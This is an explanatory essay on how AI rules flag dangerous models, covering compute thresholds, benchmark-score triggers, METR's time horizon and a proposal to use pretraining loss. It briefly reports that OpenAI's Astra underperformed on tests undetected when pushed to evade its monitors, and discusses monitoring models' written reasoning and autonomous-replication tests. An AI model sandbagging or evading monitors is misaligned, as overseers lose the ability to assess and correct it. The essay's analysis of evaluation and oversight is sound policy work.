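If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, then after three years a developer could match a model that had just reached the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP with 10²⁵ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is less than 4 per cent of the original compute. At the same rate, a capability that took the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when Biden issued his order, would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect.

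These rates describe general performance and may not hold for a particular dangerous ability. Still, the change is far larger than the rough halving that polarization may have caused in voters' response to political conditions. With compute, researchers know the direction of the change and roughly its speed, so a regulator could correct for it.

How to correct for it depends on what the threshold is for. To keep flagging the same level of capability, the threshold should fall to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years. To flag only the leading models, it should rise with the largest training runs. At fourfold growth a year, it would reach 6.4 × 10²⁶ in the same period, more than 1,700 times the first figure. Article 51 mixes the two purposes, because it calls for the threshold to account for better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it, and to reflect the state of the art, which is a reason to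 raise it.

Lennart Heim, who defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper with Leonie Koessler, later wrote a study for the Commission's research centre with Alexander Erben, Max Negele and Jaime Sevilla. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025) advises against trying to track a fixed level of capability and recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Institute for Law and AI's article offers some support for this focus, since watching the leading models closely may give others time to prepare defences before the same capabilities spread. That argument works only if the defences are ready by the time smaller developers catch up.

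### Compute spent after pre-training

Developers also spend compute in ways that the early scaling research did not cover. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and its developer adjusts it according to how well it did. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that the company xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model, about 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord saw little sign that this produced a large improvement. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ in capability, depending on how their developers divided it between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

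Training thresholds exclude inference compute, which is the compute a model uses while answering its users. Many recent models work through a problem at length before answering and tend to do better when they can use more compute. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training compute.

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference compute. By the estimate, each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute, so four tenfold increases would be equivalent to between 3⁴ = 81 and 10⁴ = 10,000 times more. The model would then perform like one trained with between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁸ FLOP. Even the lower figure is well above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the model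 was trained with a tenth of that amount.

The gains can stop well before that, because performance often levels off however much compute the user adds. Such heavy use would also cost too much for most purposes. But Ord notes that someone seeking help with a weapon may need good answers to only a few questions, and so could afford to spend a lot on each.

Ord doesn't want to abandon compute thresholds, because the most capable models will probably still need a lot of training compute and can benefit from inference compute as well. He considers adding a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, for models that developers have trained further to make heavy use of inference. This would catch more of the models the rule is meant to cover but make it harder to apply. The EU's code of practice already tells developers to take inference compute into account when they assess their most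 advanced models. That makes the assessments more realistic but doesn't help the Commission find models that the threshold misses.

### How many models will cross the threshold?

Some capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, while a growing number of others exceed it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 per cent interval of 103 to 306. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the median is 81 and the 90 per cent interval is 45 to 148.

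They also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Their median forecast is that it would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, although the 90 per cent interval runs from 6 to 35.

To make the forecast, Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then estimated the share that would go to training released models and divided it among models of different sizes, based on how training compute was distributed from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model accounted for about 90 per cent of training compute.

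A calculation shows why the moving threshold gives a steady count. Suppose the largest model uses a fifth of all training compute, and the models within a factor of ten of it together use 90% and average a third as much compute as the largest. The number of models in that group is then 0.9 ÷ (0.2 ÷ 3), or about 13. Total compute does not appear in the calculation, so it can grow fourfold a year without changing the count.

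The forecast deserves the same scrutiny as an election formula. Its growth rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold. Kumar and Manning gave the lower one three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective. They checked the method on 2020 to 2023, but they had also used those years to fit it, so the check isn't an out-of-sample test. Their database leaves out less notable models, which probably makes the forecast too low, but it also includes models that developers may never offer in Europe, so the EU could end up regulating fewer than forecast.

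Even at the bottom of the range, the EU may have to apply rules it wrote for a handful of models to more than a hundred. Hooker warned that governments were already severely short of staff with AI experience. If regulators spread their attention over 165 models, most of them no longer among the leaders, they will have less time for the most advanced ones.

A moving threshold would solve that problem but create others. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and a rival's model at 3 × 10²⁶ would fall below it without becoming any safer. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest training run. Erben and colleagues report that, of the companies making reasoning models, only China's DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

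### A record that leaves out the misses

None of these rules has been in force long enough to build much of a record. The executive order lasted less than 15 months, SB 53 is in its first year, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August 2026.

The laws' reporting rules will also limit what anyone can learn about how well the thresholds work. New York will require incident reports only from developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP. If a smaller model helps someone cause serious harm, the RAISE Act doesn't require its developer to tell the state, so the official record won't show that the threshold excluded a dangerous model. New York has also exempted the reports from its public records law, which makes it harder for outsiders to count even the harmful cases involving models above the threshold.

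*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what they changed in response. The answers should show what can go wrong with models from two leading developers. To find out whether 10²⁵ FLOP is a good threshold, the Commission would also need to know how often models below it cause such incidents.

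### Staying below the threshold

A developer's incentive to stay under a threshold depends on the duties that apply above it and on what the developer would give up to avoid them. A developer competing with the best models can't easily stay under 10²⁵ FLOP while its rivals use ten or a hundred times as much. The incentive is stronger for a company whose model would be just above the threshold. It also grows as algorithms improve, because developers can train more capable models each year without crossing the threshold.

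Hooker mainly worries here that lawmakers have not specified precisely enough how to count operations, which makes the measure easier to manipulate. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, points out that the heaviest duties under the AI Act rely on what providers themselves declare, and calls for the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could do this by comparing an estimate based on the hardware a company used with one based on the model's size and training data, protecting whistleblowers, and monitoring large clusters of AI processors.

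### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Hooker concludes that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders of the thresholds accept much of the evidence behind that view. The Institute for Law and AI's article says that compute is not a precise measure of harm and that better algorithms could undermine it, but still recommends using it as a first filter, with a way to update the threshold. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that compute's correlation with capability has weakened, but still regard it as the best available proxy before deployment.

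The defenders' best argument is that compute can be known before training, while test scores and pretraining loss become known only during or after it. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the Commission when they commit the resources for a training run. No other common indicator would allow such an early warning. A compute threshold also spares most small companies and academic researchers from the rules, because training runs above it are so expensive.

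Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts each year to a percentile of newly released models, and combining several measures in a risk index. The adjustment would limit the number of flagged models, but it would miss models that reach older capabilities with less compute. The index might catch a small, capable model. However, some of its measures would be available only after training, so it could supplement an early compute filter but not replace it.

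Hooker's criticism is therefore strongest against a fixed compute number that a regulator treats as a measure of danger, and weaker against a provisional filter that the regulator can revise or override. Bommasani and colleagues similarly describe thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as update the number. The EU's law comes closer to allowing this than California's SB 53. Ord notes that the EU could rely more on capability tests under its existing law, which SB 53 does not allow.

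Calling compute a first filter answers only part of the criticism, though. Examining the flagged models carefully could clear most of the false alarms, but it would not catch the harmful models that the filter missed, because nobody would examine them. The number of such misses is likely to grow as algorithms improve and users use more compute to run models. The EU can designate a model below the threshold, but this safeguard works only if the Commission or its scientific panel notices a model that the threshold did not flag.

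## Can a single benchmark score serve as a safety trigger?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Its score should track risk more closely than training compute does, because it measures what a model can do instead of how much computation was used to train it. A small model that has learned to break into computers would fall below a compute threshold, but a hacking test might still detect that ability.

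A single-score trigger is a rule such as "apply stronger safeguards once a model completes half of these tasks". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a rule of this kind in 2023 and withdrew it thirteen months later. The current frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't require safeguards on the basis of any single score, although OpenAI can conclude from a set of low scores that a model doesn't need them.

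### What the current frameworks require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, compares 12 companies' policies. Most of the policies describe a dangerous capability in words and then use test results to judge whether a model has it. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. That description contains no score, so somebody has to decide which score would show that a model meets it.

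OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls proxies, and sets an "indicative threshold" for each one beforehand. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores and any other evidence. If all the scores stay below their thresholds, the committee may end its review. If any score reaches its threshold, the committee can conclude that the model has the capability being tested or ask for a deeper investigation, such as testing by outside experts.

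Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it gets to a dangerous level. The company's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* tied these thresholds to a set of tests. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), allows them to draw on expert assessments and other information as well. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that it is still far from dangerous, the company may move the threshold. This is sensible when the threshold was in the wrong place, but the new one has no track record. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes most of the changes but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment with little external accountability.

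Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed scores. The company explains in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low, but concedes that they may disagree about what a good argument looks like. This approach lets a developer take account of new evidence, but outsiders have no fixed score to check the developer against.

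### The trigger that Anthropic withdrew

The original version of that policy, Anthropic (2023), came much closer to a single-score trigger. The trigger concerned autonomous replication, a model's ability to spread copies of itself and keep them running without human help. Anthropic chose both the tasks and the cut-off. Each task would take a human expert two to eight hours, and a model that succeeded more than half the time overall would need a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. A score above the cut-off could have halted development, because Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

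Anthropic listed five tasks, including a basic attack on a website's database and a simple program that uses a language model to spread between vulnerable computers. It called them placeholders that would almost certainly change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* therefore interprets the 50 per cent figure as applying to this general kind of task rather than to the five examples. It also notes that a later Anthropic report applied the figure to a suite of five tasks.

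The meaning of the 50 per cent threshold also changed. The original wording required an overall success rate of more than 50 per cent. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in early 2024, a model crossed the boundary if it passed at least half of the tasks, and it passed a task if it succeeded in one attempt out of ten. A model that solved three of the five tasks once in ten attempts, and never solved the other two, would cross this boundary with an overall success rate of 6 per cent. *Responsible Scaling*, from the policy research institute IAPS, found the Claude 3 rule hard to relate to any level of risk to society.

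The lower bar is reasonable because an attacker can often try again after a failure. Claude 3 still did not reach it. Anthropic's model card for Claude 3 (2024) reports that the model clearly failed at least three of the five tasks, though it made partial progress.

No Claude model had triggered ASL-3 by October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the rule. Reaching the old level would now lead to more testing instead of automatic safeguards, because Anthropic had decided that a model with those abilities wouldn't need ASL-3. The company also stopped committing to particular tests in advance, arguing that they could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had already replaced the placeholder tasks, and that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting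 a model to perform at its best, such as letting it reason step by step.

Anthropic's explanation for relaxing its own rule is plausible, even if such a change invites cynicism. Nobody had evidence linking a 50 per cent success rate to any harm. The number came from Anthropic's judgment in 2023, and nothing else supported it when that judgment changed.

### What happened when models passed the tests

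In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it could, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. In one test, the model had to make a low-level program run faster. The threshold was a 100-fold speedup, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

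*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold result with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts. *Claude Opus 4.6* reports a 190-fold result with the standard scaffold. Both results are above the threshold, but only the first is above the 300-fold mark, so the choice of scaffold determined whether the model appeared to match a week of expert work.

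Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because models had become too capable for most of the autonomy tests to be informative. The staff knew the work well, but they were judging their employer's product. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Despite its conclusion, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

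*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* objects that when a model passes every test for some property, people should either presume that it has the property or accept that they needed better tests. Better tests seem to be needed here, because speeding up a program is only a small part of a researcher's job. But if passing a test is such weak evidence of the capability, the test could never have worked as a trigger for safeguards. It was useful for ruling out the capability while models were still failing.

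OpenAI reached the opposite decision about its Astra model later that year. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level of cyber capability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its controls on the model immediately, without waiting to confirm the result.

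Astra then scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, and also discovered and used two flaws that weren't part of it. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of an operating system. OpenAI designated the model Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

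The perfect score on ExploitBench couldn't establish that Astra had reached the Critical level, because the benchmark uses known flaws and the level is about unknown ones. The expert sessions and the two accidental discoveries were evidence much closer to the harm. The Critical designation didn't stop the release. OpenAI had promised to halt development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused some training, strengthened its safeguards and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. It also said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework.

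### How a score and a risk come apart

OpenAI was worried about leaked questions in ExploitBench. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include a test's answers, and a model gets the same credit for remembering an answer as for working it out. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI stopped using a popular programming test after finding that leading models could reproduce some of its solutions from memory. It also audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59 per cent of these had faulty scoring that could reject correct answers. Leaks had inflated the scores, while faulty scoring had lowered them. Anthropic had used a hard subset of the same test to assess the autonomy of Claude Opus 4.5.

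A test can also saturate, meaning that models score so close to the top that it no longer tells them apart. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions from many subjects, shows how quickly scores can rise toward that point. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8 per cent on the full set. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 per cent with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, a gain of about 3 points a month. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because tools such as web search help the newer model and can even lead it to leaked answers. This is presumably why Anthropic included a blocklist for the exam in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

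None of the three frameworks uses this exam as a trigger. But if a regulator had set a threshold of 50 per cent in early 2025, thinking it was far off, a model would have crossed it in under two years. Even a model that answered every question correctly might score below 100 per cent. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated in 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to 29 per cent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model with a near-perfect score on those questions would probably have memorised the wrong answers. The exam's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68 per cent in October 2026.

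Small tests add random error to scores. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 50 per cent. Its score would usually fall between 40 and 60 per cent on a test with 100 independent questions. With 20 questions, the range would widen to about 28 to 72 per cent. A cut-off at 50 per cent would then flag or clear the model largely by luck. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks from leading conferences by 29 experts, found that only 16 per cent came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

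Even a precise score may measure the wrong activity. SWE-bench Verified accepts a change to a program if the program then passes a set of automatic checks, but software maintainers want more than that. METR asked maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed, and *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A score is also less informative if the model can recognise a test, a limitation that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges for its alignment tests.

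### Do high scores mean that people can do more?

The best evidence on this comes from controlled trials that compare people given access to AI with people who are not. In one such trial, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using their usual sources. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer.

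Biology is closer to the harms that AI developers worry about. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting and colleagues asked AI models and expert virologists difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 per cent right, while the virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. Anyone using o3's score as a safety trigger would have concluded that models could already give novices expert-level help.

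Hong and colleagues tested this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic code. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the other group (6.6 per cent) completed the core tasks, far too few to rule out a real effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

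Novices gained much more when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. So the virology score did reflect a real ability, but much of the benefit seems to disappear in the laboratory, where a novice needs manual skill and has to notice what has gone wrong.

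Scores can also mislead about how AI affects professionals' work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR had 16 experienced programmers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI, though they had expected it to save time and still believed afterwards that it had. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and about ten of the original programmers returned. By early 2026, METR estimated that AI was cutting their time by 18 per cent, with a range from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. It thought the true saving was probably larger, because many programmers kept tasks out of the study that they no longer wanted to do without AI.

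These trials suggest that a test score usually overstates what people can do with a model. But their findings go out of date, as METR's second result shows, and a proper laboratory trial takes months. A regulator also can't rely on the gap between scores and human performance when a model can act without a human. Astra built its attacks by itself, so in cybersecurity a novice's lack of skill may offer little protection.

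### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks report a percentage of tasks solved, which means little outside that benchmark. METR's time horizon is probably the best single measure of capability because it uses a unit that people understand and can in principle keep rising. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human rather than how long the model works on it.

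Kwa, West and colleagues set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from a few seconds to many hours of human work. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest, then had each model attempt the tasks several times. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the human time t:

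P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the time horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.7, the model succeeds at about 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The choice of 50 per cent matters because a model with a one-hour horizon is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

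Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour. Across about a dozen leading models since 2019, the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months. That record is as short as those behind most election formulas, but AI developers release new models every few weeks, so the trend could soon be tested against new data. Extending the trend for a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives a horizon of a little over three hours in February 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 14.5 hours.

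The trend had clearly been too slow. Kwa and colleagues had warned that it might be, because the latest models in their data already seemed to be improving faster. A doubling time of four months, closer to METR's later estimates, would have predicted about eight hours. METR had also changed its tasks in the meantime. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours.

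METR had too few long tasks to measure Opus 4.6 precisely. The 95 per cent interval for the model's time horizon ran from 6 to 98 hours, and METR described the measurement as extremely noisy because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. The top of the interval is about 16 times the bottom, or four doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, that is about 16 months of progress, so METR could not tell Opus 4.6 from a model about 5 months behind it on the trend or 11 months ahead. A trigger set at, say, 20 hours would have been useless for deciding about this model. Anthropic has since released stronger models, and measuring them properly would take many more tasks that occupy an expert for days or weeks. Such tasks are expensive to write, and timing experts on them costs even more.

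The time horizon also covers mainly software tasks with clear goals and automatic scoring. It is some evidence of whether AI could automate research or carry out a long cyberattack, but very little evidence of whether AI could help a novice grow a virus. In its review of Anthropic's decision on Opus 4.6, METR considered the time horizon alongside other test results and general experience of using the model.

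### When a low score is enough

Defenders of simple tests can reasonably argue that a test can be good for ruling out danger even if it is unreliable for signalling it. A model that can't do the easy steps of an attack is very unlikely to manage the whole attack. Testing those steps takes little effort and doesn't require a developer to know exactly what level of capability is dangerous.

It takes many failed trials to show that a model is unlikely to succeed at a task. If a model fails 30 times out of 30, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence limit. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. After 300 failures in 300 trials, the limit falls to 1 per cent and the attacker's chance to 18 per cent.

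The tester must also have worked as hard as an attacker would to draw out the model's abilities. Clearing a model requires an upper limit on what it can do, but OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound because people keep finding better prompts and tools. It tries to narrow the gap by testing models on their highest settings and in versions that rarely refuse. Anthropic originally wanted a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the dangerous level, but dropped the number in 2024 because it couldn't predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. A model might even fail on purpose. Astra managed to underperform on tests undetected when OpenAI's researchers pushed it to evade its monitors.

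The most advanced models rarely score low enough on hacking or programming tests for developers to use this argument. Cheap tests are more useful for the smaller models that a compute threshold leaves out. A regulator could skip further review of a small model that failed badly on basic hacking and biology tasks, and examine it more closely if it did well. That would catch some harmful models that the threshold misses, but the main duties in the EU, California and New York don't require developers to test models below the compute threshold.

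## Would pretraining loss be a better single measure?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, as a single measure to compare their models and help decide when to hold back. Loss falls when developers find better algorithms, which a compute threshold misses, and it has stayed informative for years while benchmarks saturated. In the two weeks after the proposal, rivals and critics checked it against data that AI companies had previously kept private.

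### How loss works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns in pretraining to predict the next one. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains pretraining loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model "I really like", looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate", and does the same for every other token. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of these probabilities.

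Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8. The loss is then:

(0.69 + 1.61 + 0.22) ÷ 3 = 0.84

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which here gives about 2.3. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Loss, also called log-perplexity, always ranks models in the same order as perplexity.

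A model can have a lower loss than another and still answer fewer questions correctly, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose one model answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly but is always 99 per cent sure, while another answers 70 per cent correctly and is always 70 per cent sure. The first is more accurate but has the higher loss, at 0.93 compared with 0.61. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model has a lower loss only if its accuracy rises enough to justify the confidence.

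### Pachocki's case

Pachocki thinks that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that later techniques mainly harness it. He published the losses of 13 released OpenAI models and one internal model on code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. The table shows some of these losses, with the abilities that OpenAI's chart attaches to them. The full list is in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026).

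| Model | Date | Loss | Ability on OpenAI's chart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 0.986 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.913 | Better answers after thinking first |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | February 2026 | 0.871 | Useful programmer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 0.828 | Cybersecurity expert |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
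| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | None given |

Perplexity fell from about 2.7 at the top of the table to about 2.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra, a seemingly small change. Yet Pachocki reports that solutions to open mathematical problems began arriving one after another when OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

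He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for bad intentions partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and models with a lower loss can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to test these models by the time anyone first uses one. He also proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would promise not to cross until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A replacement for reading a model's written reasoning would be one such milestone. He doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check the measurements, or what would happen to a company that broke its promise.

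He does admit four difficulties, listed in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) on the German site KIberblick. Developers measure loss on their own data, so their figures aren't directly comparable. You can't tell from a model's loss which tasks it can do. Techniques applied after pretraining can make a model much more capable without lowering its loss. Finally, nobody knows how low loss can go.

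Some of any text is impossible to predict, so loss has a floor. Because that floor is unknown, we can't tell how large an advance a given fall in loss represents. If the floor were 0.65, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about an eighth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him calling Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and saying he hoped the field could agree on common limits.

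### Has progress sped up sevenfold?

OpenAI's figures suggest that loss began falling much faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

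This fit has four adjustable numbers: a starting height, two slopes and the date of the break. An election formula with three variables also has four adjustable numbers, and forecasters usually had slightly more elections than METR had models. METR also used the same data to find the date of the break, which makes a break look more certain than it would if someone had predicted the date beforehand.

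The estimate of a sevenfold speed-up depends heavily on a few models. A simple line through the eight models before 2026 falls by 0.022 a year, but without GPT-3.5 it falls by only 0.010. A separate line through the five models since February falls by about 0.15 a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.20. Loss has almost certainly been falling faster in 2026, but how much faster is uncertain. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR puts the speed-up at between four and ten times, depending on the fit.

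The choice of slope makes a large difference. OpenAI's internal model, at 0.732, is 0.032 above the top of the range that worries Pachocki. OpenAI would cover that distance in about two and a half months at the recent pace, but would need nearly a year and a half at the earlier pace.

The recent pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the steep slope is OpenAI catching up. GPT-4.5 supports the idea of a delay, because this unusually large model reached a loss of 0.876 in February 2025 and OpenAI's next models had higher losses until a year later. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a small part to AI automating the work.

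Other indicators put the acceleration at a different time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, sped up by about 90 per cent in April 2024. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly moved that year. Techkoll reports that loss fell steeply in 2026, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index showed a matching acceleration.

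As one possible explanation, METR researchers have hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use the tokens they write while working on a problem, and that improvements in this skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes.

The timing also varies between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes the 2024 acceleration in Epoch's index to OpenAI's models alone and finds that Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the break is less clear because its loss had already been falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. A break in one company's series is therefore weak evidence about the whole industry.

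### Similar losses, different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, because a developer can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that a limit based on loss has three drawbacks.

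His main objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, which developers apply after pretraining. The table compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic calls AECI. The figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
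| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by only 0.002 while the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

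Kaplan's examples, a handful of models from 2024 and early 2025, show that models with the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability, which is enough to undermine a limit based on loss alone. These examples can't show how closely loss and capability are related in general, because Kaplan chose them to illustrate the problem and they come from the period when developers were first applying reinforcement learning on a large scale.

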